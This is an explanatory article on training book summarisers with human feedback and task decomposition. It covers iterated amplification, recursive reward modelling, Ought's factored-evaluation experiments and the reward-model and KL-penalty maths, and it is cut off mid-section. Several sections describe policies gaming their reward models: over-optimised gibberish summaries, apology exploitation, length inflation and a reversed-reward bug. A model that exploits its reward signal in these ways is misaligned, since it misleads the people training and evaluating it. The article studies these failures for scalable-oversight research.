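# Combining reinforcement learning from human feedback with task decomposition for long texts

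## Why split a long text before asking people to judge a model's work?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a language model on people's judgements of its output. Task decomposition splits a task into smaller tasks whose answers help someone to do the larger one or to judge it. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang et al., 2021) describes how a team at OpenAI combined the two to train a model that summarises entire novels. A program cuts the book into passages, the model summarises each passage, then summarises batches of those summaries, and so on until a single summary remains. People gave feedback on the separate steps without having read the book.

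The novels were a test case for a broader problem that researchers call scalable oversight, which is how to supervise a model on work that people cannot easily judge unaided because checking it takes too long or requires expertise they lack. Book summaries are a convenient example because anyone could judge one after reading the book, but almost nobody will read a whole book for that purpose.

### How people teach a model to summarise

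A language model is a program that predicts text. It handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its developers first train it to predict each next token in an enormous body of writing. After this pretraining, the model can continue a passage fluently, but OpenAI's plain-language account of the project, *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021), says such models are not very good at summarising. Fine-tuning is a second, much smaller round of training on examples of one kind of work, which adjusts the model's internal numbers so that it does that work better. The model being fine-tuned to write the summaries is called the policy.

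People can supply demonstrations or comparisons for this. In a demonstration, a labeller (a person paid to produce training data) reads a passage and writes a good summary of it. Training then makes the policy more likely to produce that summary when given that passage. This supervised method is called behavioural cloning. In a comparison, the labeller reads the passage and two summaries from the policy, and picks the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns from many such choices to score summaries as people would, and reinforcement learning then adjusts the policy towards higher scores.

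Labellers need to have read the source to give either kind of feedback. Even for passages of around 600 tokens, a page or two of a novel, Wu and colleagues estimated that reading takes 2.5 minutes, while choosing between two summaries takes 1.5 minutes.

"Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback" trains a model to write abstractive summaries, which retell a text in new words, rather than extractive ones, which copy sentences from it. Copying works badly for fiction because a typical sentence describes a small action or detail, and no sentence states the plot.

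An automatic score would remove the need for human readers. The usual one for summaries, ROUGE, measures how many words and word sequences a summary shares with a reference summary written by a person. A summary can share most of its words with the reference and still name the wrong murderer, while a good summary in different words scores poorly. Wu and colleagues tested their models on BookSum, a collection of books with human-written summaries, and compared them with an "extractive oracle", which uses the reference summary to choose the sentences it copies from the book, so as to get the highest score. The oracle scores 46.6 on the version of ROUGE that counts single words, and their best model scores 43.2, though the model leads on pairs of words, 10.6 to 9.2. These results show how high a score copying can get, but they don't prove that ROUGE put the worse summary first, because nobody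 rated the copied sentences for quality.

Such a score causes more serious trouble when developers train a model to maximise it. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) calls BLEU, the corresponding score for machine translation, a poor proxy for actual performance and warns that optimising it directly produces degenerate output.

### What it costs to judge a whole book

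Labellers at OpenAI needed over 12 hours on average to read a full book, and over an hour more to write a summary. Wu and colleagues estimate that this takes more than 50 times as long as a single task in their decomposed scheme. In the time their main experiments used for about 100,000 demonstrations and comparisons on small tasks, labellers could have summarised at most 2,000 different books. Existing datasets would not have provided enough summaries either, since those scraped from study guides typically cover a few hundred well-known titles. One that they cite has 439 pairs of book and summary.

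The factor of 50 applies to a dataset with one summary per reading. A person who has spent 12 hours on a novel could write several summaries of it. Wu and colleagues grant that this might save a lot of time, though they found it hard to get contractors to write several distinct ones. It is easier to use one reading for several ratings. For the project's final evaluation, each labeller read a book once and then rated summaries from several models. So for comparisons, direct feedback on books probably takes somewhat less time than the factor of 50 implies, but still far more than a task that takes a quarter of an hour.

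The second obstacle in 2021 was the model's context window, which is the limit on how much text it can take in at a time. The GPT-3 models that the team fine-tuned had a window of 2,048 tokens, or about 1,500 English words, and the training books averaged over 100,000 words, so the policy could not read a book in one go. Windows have since grown enough to hold whole novels, but a labeller would still need 12 hours to read a book.

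Decomposition addresses both problems. The policy only works on short inputs, and a labeller judging a summary of several chapters reads the model's summaries of their parts instead of the chapters themselves. OpenAI presents this second benefit as the method's main advantage. The drawback is that the labeller's judgement then depends on text written by a model. Two research proposals from 2018 had argued that this is an acceptable way to supervise hard tasks, and the book project took its design from them.

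### Iterated amplification

In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) consider tasks that a person can neither demonstrate nor judge, such as designing a city's transit system. They propose letting the person get help from copies of the model being trained.

A person H and a model X are given a question Q that is too hard for either alone. H thinks of a subquestion Q₁ that would help, and a copy of X answers it with A₁. H reads the answer and asks Q₂, and after a fixed number k of these exchanges, H writes a final answer A. The full record is (Q, Q₁, A₁, …, Qₖ, Aₖ, A). Christiano and colleagues call the combination of H and the copies the amplified system. They then train X to answer Q with A directly, without the intermediate steps. Once X has improved, H works with the improved copies, which makes the amplified system better and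 gives X a new target to imitate.

At first X answers at random and can't help H, so X learns only the simple answers that H can give alone. Once X can answer simple questions, H can answer slightly harder ones by breaking them into simple ones, and X learns those answers too. If all goes well, X becomes a single model that approximates what a huge team of copies of H would have answered. The standard for a good answer is implicit in which subquestions H asks and how H combines the replies, with no outside measure at any point.

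A person could not do all of this, so another model learns to imitate how H asks subquestions and combines the answers. That model then generates most of the training data, and H only provides the examples it learns from.

Christiano and colleagues tested the scheme on five algorithmic puzzles. In one, the model was given a reshuffling σ of 64 items and had to find where item x ends up after many repetitions. Because σ²ᵏ(x) = σᵏ(σᵏ(x)), the question of where x lands after 32 shuffles can be split into two questions about 16 shuffles, each of which splits into two about 8. In the other four, the model had to find the value of a variable in a chain of assignments, the sum of a function over a pattern of inputs, the distance between two points in a network, and the root of the tree containing a given point.

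X learned all five, at worst modestly slower than a model that trained on correct answers. Ordinary supervised training needed tens of millions of labelled examples, while amplification needed, in the paper's words, "tens of thousands of examples" of decomposition from the expert, ranging from 6,000 to 24,000 depending on the puzzle. These two figures measure different things, and amplification reduced only the expert's work. X still trained on a great many questions, with answers from the amplified system in place of correct ones, and each question took about twice as much computation.

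The expert was a hand-coded program, not a person, and it split every question using a recipe the researchers already knew to be correct. Christiano and colleagues say their experiments do not show whether people can decompose interesting real tasks, or whether a model could learn the messier decompositions people would produce. The result shows that the training loop is stable and that X can bootstrap itself without an external reward, provided someone can supply good decompositions.

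### Recursive reward modelling

The second proposal came from DeepMind a few weeks after the first, and it keeps the person as the judge. Leike and colleagues begin with ordinary reward modelling, in which a person evaluates a policy's behaviour, a reward model learns to predict the evaluations, and the policy trains against those predictions. They first train an agent A₁ this way on a task that people can evaluate unaided. A₁ then helps the person evaluate a harder task in order to train A₂. In general, Aₖ₋₁ helps the person train Aₖ.

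"Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling" gives the example of a model that writes fantasy novels. Rating a draft would mean reading the entire book, so other models help the rater by extracting the plot, checking spelling and grammar, summarising how the characters develop and assessing the flow of the prose. Each of these jobs is narrower than writing a novel and produces much less text. Most educated people could do them, so people can train the helpers with plain reward modelling. In another example, a model writes research papers while a helper checks whether it carried out the experiments correctly and whether the paper reports them accurately.

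The proposal relies on the claim that judging an outcome is often easier than producing it. Leike and colleagues support this with an analogy from the theory of computation. Finding a round trip through a network that visits every point exactly once can take exponential time with known methods, while checking a proposed trip is quick. They note that when the only possible outputs are yes and no, judging an answer is as hard as finding it, but asking for an explanation along with the answer tends to make judging easier again.

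Their paper describes two weaknesses. The judging has to be divided so that helpers check every aspect of the work, because the new agent may take an unchecked aspect in any direction. They also leave open whether one agent's mistakes lead to larger mistakes in the next, though they suggest that small errors might die out if the training corrects itself.

Leike and colleagues regard recursive reward modelling as a form of iterated amplification that trains on rewards instead of imitation. Wu and colleagues say their book project can be seen as either. It is iterated amplification with a fixed way of splitting the task and training that starts with the smallest pieces. It is also recursive reward modelling if the lower summaries are seen as help for the person who judges the higher ones.

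### Does the work divide?

Both proposals assume that a hard task can be divided into pieces that someone can handle separately. Christiano and colleagues argue that the division need not be efficient, since there is something to learn from if ten copies of the model together do even 10 percent better than one. They find it encouraging that human organisations often outperform individuals. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, notes that the assumption could fail because some problems may be solvable only by a flash of insight, which a tree of people passing questions to one another might never have. He concludes that amplification will be powerful enough if a suitably trained person can always break a task they cannot solve into easier ones.

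The comparison with organisations has a weakness: an employee normally knows what the firm is trying to make, whereas in the strict version of the idea, a person working on a subtask sees only that subtask. Ought, a research non-profit, called this factored cognition and spent a little over a year testing it on people. Its *Factored Cognition* describes the aim as solving difficult problems by combining small contributions from individuals who do not know the big picture.

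The first trials, in late 2018, used reading comprehension questions from the SAT, the American college entrance test. Ought (2018) ran seven one-hour online sessions with seven to ten participants each. Software passed subquestions among them, and in most sessions a participant had 90 seconds for each. Questions that take one person five to ten minutes took the groups at least one to two hours, so they finished only a few of those they attempted. Ought was reluctant to draw conclusions, and said factored cognition seemed neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard. Its staff were confident that the same participants could learn to solve such questions reliably with more practice and time. They also thought the sessions had probably not yet reached the central difficulty of the problem.

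A related experiment used a relay instead of a tree of questions. Goldhaber and Evans report in *Solving math problems by relay* that 103 volunteer programmers worked on mathematical programming puzzles for ten minutes each, leaving their notes and code for the next person. They started 40 puzzles, spent 48 hours in total and solved four. On one puzzle, 41 people took turns without solving it, probably because of a single wrong line of code that nobody had time to find. One player recalled in the comments that, for some puzzles, they spent the full ten minutes reading what others had tried. Players made progress when the previous person had left a clear, self-contained next step, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

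The four in 40 result is limited evidence because the volunteers were new to the format, many worked on only a few puzzles, and some could not have solved them alone even with unlimited time. Goldhaber and Evans did not rigorously compare the relay with solo work, and say only that relay by inexperienced players is probably less efficient. Everyone in the relay could also see the whole problem and all the notes, so it tested handing work over more than dividing it.

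In 2019 Ought switched from asking people to produce answers in parts to asking them to evaluate answers in parts. Its *What we do and why* (2019) gives several reasons. Splitting up the production of an answer had required extremely large trees of work for any task of interest. Checking an answer is often easier than producing one. If an expert or a trained model can already give good answers, there is no point in rebuilding that ability from small pieces of work. Finally, a model trained on records of how people decompose a task gets examples of the intended behaviour but no measure of how bad a departure from it is, which evaluations provide.

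In the new set-up, the judge was like a labeller who had not read the book. The judge had to decide what a music critic thought of an album, but could read at most 650 characters and so never saw the whole review. Two experts had read it, one honest and one trying to mislead, and neither could falsify a quotation. The judge could ask them up to six questions, and whenever the experts disagreed on an answer, a different judge settled that disagreement by the same procedure. Ought reported that it had not yet shown the method to work reliably. Good strategies did not emerge from practice as its staff had hoped, and the trees of subquestions were still too big. One extreme case ran for over two months, used 42 subquestions and 195 assignments among 22 participants, and never reached a verdict.

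The last experiment in the series, described in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (Ought, 2020), was simpler and is the only one with usable accuracy figures. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert, wrote a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false, and built an argument for the claim. Ought tested every argument in two forms. In the shallow form, quotations from the review supported the claim directly. In the deeper form, they supported intermediate claims, which supported the main one. A second expert added quotations meant as rebuttals. Each judge saw a single step and estimated how likely it was to hold. At least four judges looked at every step, and the claim counted as true only if all of its steps passed.

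Ought analysed 49 claims and 2,722 judgements. People who saw only the bare claim did no better than chance, as expected. With the settings Ought reports as best for each form, accuracy was 65 percent for the shallow arguments and 69 percent for the deeper ones. Calling every claim false would have scored 51 percent. With the deeper arguments, only one of the 11 claims that passed was false, but 14 of the 24 true claims were rejected.

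Those figures are flattering, because Ought chose the settings for each form of argument separately, after seeing the data. Under two other settings, the accuracy of the deeper arguments was 59 and 55 percent. Ought's staff also wrote the claims, with instructions to pick ones that suited a two-level argument. Judges disagreed widely about the same step. The results do not establish that the deeper form beats the shallow one, which is the most important comparison for a theory that more decomposition increases ability.

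The errors are more informative than the averages. One false claim was that a film was about high-school activists, and the supporting quotations mentioned "rich kids" and "slumming brats". Scattered remarks elsewhere in the review made clear that the reviewer meant immature people in their twenties, but no short quotation could correct a judge's mistake. In other cases judges failed to notice that a key piece of evidence was missing, which is hard to do when you see only the evidence provided. Similarly, some true claims failed because a reviewer can convey over a whole paragraph that a film is good without saying so in any single sentence.

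Ought stopped these experiments at the end of 2019 and began building Elicit, at first a tool for forecasters. Wei Dai later commented on the LessWrong post *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* (Evans, 2020) that the results did not seem very conclusive, and asked what this implied for schemes of this kind. That reading seems fair, since the experiments were small and exploratory, and the participants were still learning the format. The results neither refute the assumption nor give it much support.

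Wu and colleagues, citing Ought, wrote that it remains an open question how far natural tasks can be decomposed. They chose book summarization, where nobody has to work out how to split the task because a fixed algorithm cuts the book into pieces of similar length. Every job in the resulting tree is to summarize a short text, so the model only has to learn to do that.

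## How do human preferences become a training signal for summaries?

The book project's method for training on human preferences came from two earlier OpenAI studies. Both used texts short enough for labellers to read in full, so the quality of their judgements did not depend on task decomposition. In the first study, the labellers' choices trained the models to copy from the source text. The second study's models avoided this and produced summaries that people preferred to human-written ones, but too much optimization against the reward model made the summaries worse.

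### Models that learned to copy

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) trained a version of GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, with 774 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). It covered four tasks. In two, the model continued a passage from a book in a cheerful or a vividly descriptive style. In the other two, it summarised news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, or posts from the discussion site Reddit, where authors often add their own short summary labelled "TL;DR" (too long; didn't read). For each input, a labeller picked the best of four outputs, so they could compare several outputs after reading the input once.

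The team first asked labellers to score outputs from 1 to 10. Two good labellers often used the scale differently, and scores drifted during training as labellers got used to the changing outputs. Having labellers choose the best of several outputs avoids both problems.

The style tasks needed only 5,000 of these choices. Labellers then preferred the trained model's continuations to the original model's in 86 to 88 percent of cases. The team collected 60,000 choices for summaries, and labellers preferred the resulting model's summaries to the human-written reference summaries 96 percent of the time on Reddit and 84 percent on news.

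However, the model mostly copied whole sentences from the source, 71 percent of the time on Reddit and 98 percent on news. Labellers slightly preferred lead-3, a simpler method that copies the first three sentences of the text. Ziegler and colleagues called their models "smart copiers" because the models chose what to copy. On Reddit, the model repeated a post's first three words 28 percent of the time, but only 0.2 percent of the time when the post began with a greeting such as "hi". It may not have learned to skip greetings from the human feedback, since the original model skipped them too.

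The model may have learned to copy because copying is the easiest way to be accurate. The instructions told labellers to penalise false statements but did not mention copying. When the researchers checked 30 summaries from each dataset themselves, they found 26 of the copying model's Reddit summaries and 29 of its news summaries accurate. For a model trained by behavioural cloning on the reference summaries, the figures were 8 and 19, and its errors often came from swapping names or merging sentences that did not belong together. Labellers may also have favoured copying because it takes much less time to recognise a copied sentence than to check a paraphrase, so those in a hurry may have simply looked for copies. Under either explanation, the training worked as designed, and the problem was what the labels rewarded.

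Low agreement between researchers and labellers supports the view that the labels were poor. Two of the researchers, choosing independently among four Reddit summaries, picked the same one 61 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent expected by chance. A researcher and a labeller agreed only 38 or 46 percent of the time (the paper gives both figures).

In Ziegler and colleagues' experiments, labellers judged the policy's latest outputs while it was still training, and the team regularly retrained the reward model on their answers. By the time the team found a careless labeller through quality checks, some of that person's choices could already have gone into the reward model. A bug in any part of the system also stopped all of it. The team concluded that batches would be better: collect labels, train the reward model, train the policy with the reward model held fixed, then collect labels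 on the new policy's outputs.

### Better labels

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, adopted that plan but put much more work into hiring and training labellers. They hired them through a freelancing platform and two labelling companies, paid them by the hour, and trained them on shared examples in which the researchers explained their own choices. Labellers could ask questions in a chat room and sometimes discussed disagreements with a researcher by video call. The team kept the good labellers for the whole project and dismissed the weakest.

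The labelling task also changed. Before seeing the post, a labeller wrote down what each summary seemed to mean, which exposed ambiguities that are easy to miss once you know what the post says. The labeller then read the post and marked on a nine-point scale which of two summaries was better and how confident they were.

On pairs of summaries from one of the supervised models, labellers agreed with researchers 77 percent of the time and researchers agreed with each other 73 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for random choice. The 77 percent covers only the pairs that researchers had labelled most heavily, and labellers' estimated agreement with researchers across the whole training set is about 73 percent. Much of the remaining disagreement probably comes from the task, since researchers' agreement rose to about 95 percent when they discussed a comparison. Taking the majority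 view of three labellers raised agreement with researchers from 72 to 77 percent, but the team usually collected only one label per pair to cover more pairs.

It is unclear how much of the improvement came from collecting labels in batches. In the reviews published by the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, one reviewer of *Learning to summarize with human feedback* (2020) asked whether the claim that batches work better than continuous collection had been tested. The paper has no experiment comparing the two. In the 2019 study, continuous collection did better than using only labels on the original model's outputs, winning about 65 percent of comparisons. That result isn't evidence against batches, because later batches include outputs from newer policies.

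Better labels were probably not the only reason copying fell. The 2020 models were also larger, and reinforcement learning started from a model already trained to imitate human summaries. That starting point probably matters a lot for copying, because in the 2019 study the same change alone cut whole-sentence copying from 71 to 6 percent on Reddit and from 98 to 30 percent on news.

### From choices to a score

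To build the reward model, Stiennon and colleagues took the supervised summariser and added an output that gives a single number in place of the next token. They trained it to minimise this loss, a measure of how badly its scores fit the labellers' choices:

loss(r) = −E[log σ(r(x, yᵢ) − r(x, y₁₋ᵢ))]

Here x is the post, and y₀ and y₁ are the two summaries. The labeller preferred yᵢ, where i is 0 or 1, over y₁₋ᵢ. The reward model's score for a summary y of the post x is r(x, y). The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a probability. E is the average over all comparisons in the dataset, and log is the natural logarithm.

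Suppose the reward model gives the first summary 1.2 and the second 0.4. The difference is 0.8, and σ(0.8) is 0.69, so the scores imply a 69 percent chance that a labeller prefers the first. The loss is −log 0.69, or 0.37, if the labeller chose the first summary, and −log 0.31, or 1.17, if the labeller chose the second. Training corrects the scores more in the second case.

The loss depends only on the difference between scores, so adding 5 to every score would not change it. The team therefore shifted the scores after training so that the human reference summaries averaged 0. A summary that scores 1.2 has about a 77 percent chance of being preferred to a reference summary that scores 0.

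### Why the score is not the whole reward

The policy could now train to maximise r alone, but the reward model has only seen certain kinds of summaries, and its scores for anything very different are unreliable. The full reward therefore includes a KL penalty:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[πᴿᴸ(y|x) / πˢᶠᵀ(y|x)]

πᴿᴸ(y|x) is the probability that the policy, at its current point in training, writes the summary y when given the post x. πˢᶠᵀ(y|x) is the probability that the supervised model it started as would write the same summary (SFT stands for supervised fine-tuning). The logarithm of their ratio is positive when the policy has become more likely to write this summary than it was at the start. The weight β sets how much that costs.

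For the summary with a score of 1.2, a β of 0.02 and a log-probability ratio of 10 give a penalty of 0.02 × 10 = 0.2, which lowers the reward to 1.0. A log ratio of 10 means the policy is about 22,000 times more likely than the original model to write this exact summary. If the summary is 40 tokens long, each token only needs to be about 1.3 times more likely on average to produce that ratio.

The penalty is named after the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of this log ratio over the policy's own summaries and measures how far the policy has drifted. In their main runs, Stiennon and colleagues used a β of 0.05 and ended with divergences of 18 for the smaller policy and 14 for the larger. The average penalties were therefore 0.9 and 0.7, which are large compared with typical differences in score.

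The penalty also keeps the policy from settling on a single way of writing. When Ziegler and colleagues removed it in an experiment where an automatic classifier rewarded positive sentiment, the output turned into strings such as "easily easily easily!". A programming error in the same project showed that the penalty preserves only fluency. The error reversed the reward, so the policy learned to produce what labellers disliked most, while the penalty kept its output close to natural language. Because labellers had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, the model learned to write fluent, sexually explicit continuations of innocent passages. The researchers were asleep during the training and discovered the problem only after it had finished.

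The policy that would earn the highest possible reward multiplies the original model's probability for each summary by e^(r/β), then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. At a β of 0.05, a score advantage of 0.8 would multiply one summary's odds against another by about nine million. Real training stops well short of this optimum, but the formula shows that the size of the scores matters as well as their order. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution* that two reward models can rank every pair of answers identically and still produce different policies, because doubling all the scores has the same effect as halving β.

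### What the PPO algorithm does

The proximal policy optimisation (PPO) algorithm adjusts the policy. The policy first writes summaries for a batch of several hundred posts. The reward model scores each completed summary, and the program subtracts the KL penalty from the score. Because a single number for 40 tokens gives little indication of which tokens helped, another network, the value function, estimates at each token how much reward the finished summary will earn. PPO compares the actual reward with that estimate, then makes the summary's tokens more likely in that context if the result was better than expected and less likely if it was worse.

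PPO also limits how far each update can move the policy from the previous one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes this as a clipped objective, in which moving a probability further in the same direction brings no gain once an update has changed it by more than a set amount. The KL penalty, by contrast, limits the total drift from the original model. The updated policy then writes new summaries, and the cycle repeats.

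Stiennon and colleagues ran this process for a million summaries without having people judge them during training. This is the practical reason for having a reward model, which learns from tens of thousands of human choices and can then score a million summaries. The training still required a lot of computation. The larger policy took about 320 GPU-days, equivalent to 320 specialised processors running for a day.

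A simpler method, best-of-N, doesn't train the policy. The supervised model writes N summaries of a post, and the program keeps the one the reward model scores highest. At the same average score, labellers found these summaries similar in quality to PPO's. But the model has to write N summaries every time someone wants one.

### Results on Reddit posts and news

The final dataset held 64,832 comparisons, which took labellers thousands of hours. The posts were at most 512 tokens long, and roughly two thirds were about relationships. The summaries had to be shorter than 48 tokens.

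Labellers preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with human feedback to the reference summaries 61 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent for a supervised model ten times larger. For a 6.7-billion-parameter model trained with human feedback, the rate was around 70 percent. On a 1-to-7 Likert scale for overall quality, labellers gave that model's summaries the top score 45 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for the supervised model of the same size and 23 percent for the references. The largest gain was in coverage, or how much of the post's important information the summary includes.

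Some of this advantage comes from length. The trained policies wrote summaries close to the upper length limit, and a longer summary can cover more. Stiennon and colleagues estimated the effect with a statistical model that predicts labellers' choices from which system wrote each summary and how the summaries' lengths compare. With lengths set equal, the larger model's preference rate fell by about five points, to around 65 percent. Length explained about a third of its advantage over the supervised model.

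Beating the references is also a modest standard, because they are whatever summaries people happened to write for their own posts. Comparing with the supervised models is more useful, but the team had no baseline trained on new demonstrations that took the same labelling time to collect.

The policies also worked on news articles, although they had trained only on Reddit. This table gives the average length and overall rating from Stiennon and colleagues:

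| Source of the news summary | Average length (characters) | Overall rating (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| First three sentences of the article | 475 | 6.23 |
| T5, an 11-billion-parameter model trained on news summaries | 316 | 5.92 |
| Human-written reference | 314 | 5.54 |
| 6.7-billion model, supervised on news | 300 | 5.40 |
| 6.7-billion model, human feedback on Reddit | 175 | 5.25 |
| 6.7-billion model, supervised on Reddit | 127 | 4.41 |

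The model trained with human feedback nearly matched one trained on news summaries, with summaries little more than half as long. But copying the article's first three sentences still beat everything else, as it had in 2019. To find out why, the researchers read 20 cases, out of a sample of 143, in which labellers had strongly preferred the copied sentences to the reference summary. In 13, the reference left out a key point, usually because the newspaper had written it for readers who had already seen the headline. In 10, it contained information that was not in the article. The researchers found the labellers' judgements reasonable. The 2019 labellers' preference for copied news sentences over the references therefore looks less like carelessness than it did.

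### Where the reward model went wrong

In several tests the reward model performed nearly as well as a person. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the larger reward model scored the correct version higher about 97 percent of the time. On news summaries, which it had never trained on, it agreed with labellers 66.5 percent of the time, close to the 66.9 percent rate at which labellers agreed with each other.

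The reward model was biased towards longer summaries, however. Labellers edited summaries to improve them, and other labellers compared the versions without knowing which had been edited. When the edit made a summary longer, the reward model scored it higher about 89 percent of the time, as often as people preferred it. When the edit made it shorter, people still preferred it 76 percent of the time, but the larger reward model scored it higher only 63 or 66 percent of the time (the paper gives both figures). On posts from a forum for sharing embarrassing stories, not asking for advice, the smaller reward model usually scored a reference summary higher when "What should I do?" was added at the end. The phrase is common in summaries of relationship posts, which make up most of the training data.

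To find out how far a policy could safely raise its reward-model score, Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of policies against an earlier version of the reward model, each with a weaker KL penalty than the last. Labellers compared the resulting summaries with the reference summaries. The summaries improved with light training but got worse with more, even though the reward model predicted further improvement. This is called over-optimisation, and at its most extreme, labellers tended to prefer the summaries with lower scores.

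The most heavily optimized policy had a KL divergence of 250, compared with 14 and 18 for the final models. Its summary of a post by a 28-year-old man who wanted to learn gymnastics began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby", described harm to his fitness, and ended with a swear-filled plea to change "this policy". Its summaries of posts about a broken fridge, a lazy colleague and a girlfriend who kept talking to her ex used much the same phrases, but still conveyed roughly what each post was about. The reward model had apparently learned to give high scores to urgency, detail and requests for help, without being trained on any summary that took all three to this extreme.

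ROUGE, the score based on shared words, has the same problem. When the team used best-of-N to select for ROUGE, quality peaked earlier and much lower than when they selected with a reward model.

Working in batches is a partial remedy because labellers can judge the strange outputs that a reward model overrates. After training policies against their third reward model, Stiennon and colleagues collected more than 8,000 comparisons of summaries from two of those policies. They added these to the training data for the fourth reward model, which they used for their final results. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) cites work by Wolf and colleagues in which retraining on fresh feedback slowed over-optimisation, but with smaller gains each round.

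### What later work says about over-optimisation

Testing over-optimisation with people is expensive, since every new policy needs new comparisons. In 2023 Gao, Schulman and Hilton replaced the people with a separate reward model whose scores they treated as the truth. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) reproduces their curves, which cover reward models of several sizes and both PPO and best-of-N. In each case the score that the policy was maximising diverged from the separate model's score. The problem therefore extends beyond Reddit summaries and PPO.

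*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example of a reward model that looks sound in testing but still steers training toward a worse output. A model has three possible outputs. Two are ordinary, with true quality of 0.9 and 0.6, and each appears 49 percent of the time. The third appears 2 percent of the time and has a quality of only 0.4, but a superficial feature gives it the highest reward. Tests on typical outputs would mostly cover the two ordinary ones, which the reward model ranks correctly. Reinforcement learning then shifts probability to the third.

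*Chasing the Tail* (2025) generalises this in a theoretical analysis. Training concentrates on the outputs with the highest scores, so errors there matter most. A reward model that correctly ranks only the best tenth of outputs can still guide a policy to nearly the best achievable result, while one that reverses the order of the best outputs leads to over-optimisation even if it is right about all the others. On this account, the average agreement with labellers that Stiennon and colleagues report is a weak guide to how much a policy can be trained against a reward model before it over-optimises.

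An imperfect reward model doesn't always make true quality rise and then fall. If its scores were all too high by the same amount, they would still rank every output correctly, and selecting on them would do no harm. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives this example and cites an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues of methods that select among finished outputs. Depending on how the errors relate to quality, true quality can rise steadily, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover.

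This problem still occurs in practice. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. The policy apologised more and more until training collapsed.

### Length bias since 2020

Length bias also remains common, though most recent evidence comes from chat models answering questions. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) reports that training Qwen3-8B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, with GRPO doubled its average answer length on one benchmark, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. GRPO is a standard method related to PPO that compares several answers to the same prompt and needs no value function. The paper also introduces a variant that adjusts rewards for length. In its developers' own test, the variant kept the average at 1,178 tokens, while the benchmark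 score still rose from 77.2 to 92.8.

Developers have also tried to remove the bias from the reward model before training begins. MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, reports in *MiniMax-M1* (2025) that reward models that had passed their checks often still pushed the policy towards longer answers during reinforcement learning. The company now monitors length throughout training and recalibrates the reward model when answers get longer without getting better.

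Such corrections can go too far. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including the top model in a public ranking, on school mathematics problems. Each model had to choose between a wrong answer and a correct one, which was either concise (171 words on average) or padded (477 words). Padding should not affect the choice. An older model usually chose the correct answer when it was padded, but did no better than chance when it was concise. Several newer models, whose developers had selected training data to remove the preference for length, showed the opposite bias and chose the wrong answer more often when the correct one was padded. Fein and colleagues reduced both biases by finding the pattern of internal activity that separates padded from concise answers and subtracting it from the model's calculations.

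Removing one bias may also strengthen another. Lamparth and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter chat model with a penalty for every token it wrote. Its answers became shorter, as intended, but it also expressed more confidence and gave fewer correct answers to open-ended factual questions. The same training without the length penalty left confidence and accuracy unchanged. They suggest that length and a confident tone both earn reward, so the policy learns to express more confidence when length is no longer rewarded. This was one experiment on a small model, repeated with four random seeds, and it does not show how often this happens elsewhere.

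Lamparth and colleagues' criticism of how researchers test such fixes applies more widely. Researchers usually test the corrected reward model on a fixed collection of answers, but a policy trained against it will write different answers. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score on the fixed collection can show whether a bias has gone or moved. They also found that none of 30 published corrections included the evidence needed to tell. They recommend training a policy against the corrected reward model, or using it to select answers, then checking the resulting answers for length, confidence and flattery as well as correctness.

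## How does the combined training work on a whole book?

Wu and colleagues kept most of the training method that had worked on Reddit posts. Their main addition is the program that turns a book into a couple of hundred short summarising tasks.

### Dividing the book into a tree of tasks

If a text is short enough, the model summarises it directly. Otherwise the program splits the text into chunks of similar length, repeats this procedure on each chunk, and has the model summarise the resulting summaries, joined in order. For a whole book this produces a tree of tasks. The tasks at the bottom are leaf tasks, in which the model summarises a passage of the original text. All the others are composition tasks, in which it summarises a series of summaries from lower in the tree without access to the original text.

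Each task in the tree has a height and a depth. Height is the task's longest distance down to a leaf, so a leaf task has height 0 and a task that combines leaf summaries has height 1. Depth is the task's distance from the final summary at the top, which has depth 0.

Leaf passages are usually about 600 tokens long. A task at height 1 combines 10 to 13 leaf summaries. A higher task combines up to eight summaries, but often there is not enough text and it combines fewer, sometimes only two. A leaf summary can have at most 128 tokens, a summary at height 1 at most 192, and any summary above that at most 384. Wu and colleagues raised the last limit from 192 partway through the project, but typical lengths stayed much closer to 192. Before a labeller sees a summary, the program cuts off any text over the limit. Each step should shrink the text by a factor of five to ten, though the factor is usually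 smaller at the top.

The program strips out publishing details with hand-written rules, and labellers leave the summary empty when some get through. It tries to cut the book at white space, such as the blank lines between chapters, but can't always do so. A random seed, a number that fixes the program's random choices, determines exactly where the cuts fall. Wu and colleagues found that changing only the seed significantly changed the policy's summaries of the same book, even when they removed all randomness from its writing.

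In outline, the procedure looks like this, where `earlier` stores the summaries that the model has already written at each depth:

```
function summarise(text, depth):
    if text is short enough:
        source = text
    else:
        source = ""
        for each chunk in split(text):
            source = source + summarise(chunk, depth + 1)
    summary = model(earlier[depth], source)
    add summary to earlier[depth]
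    return summary

summarise(book, 0)
```

### A book of 120,000 tokens

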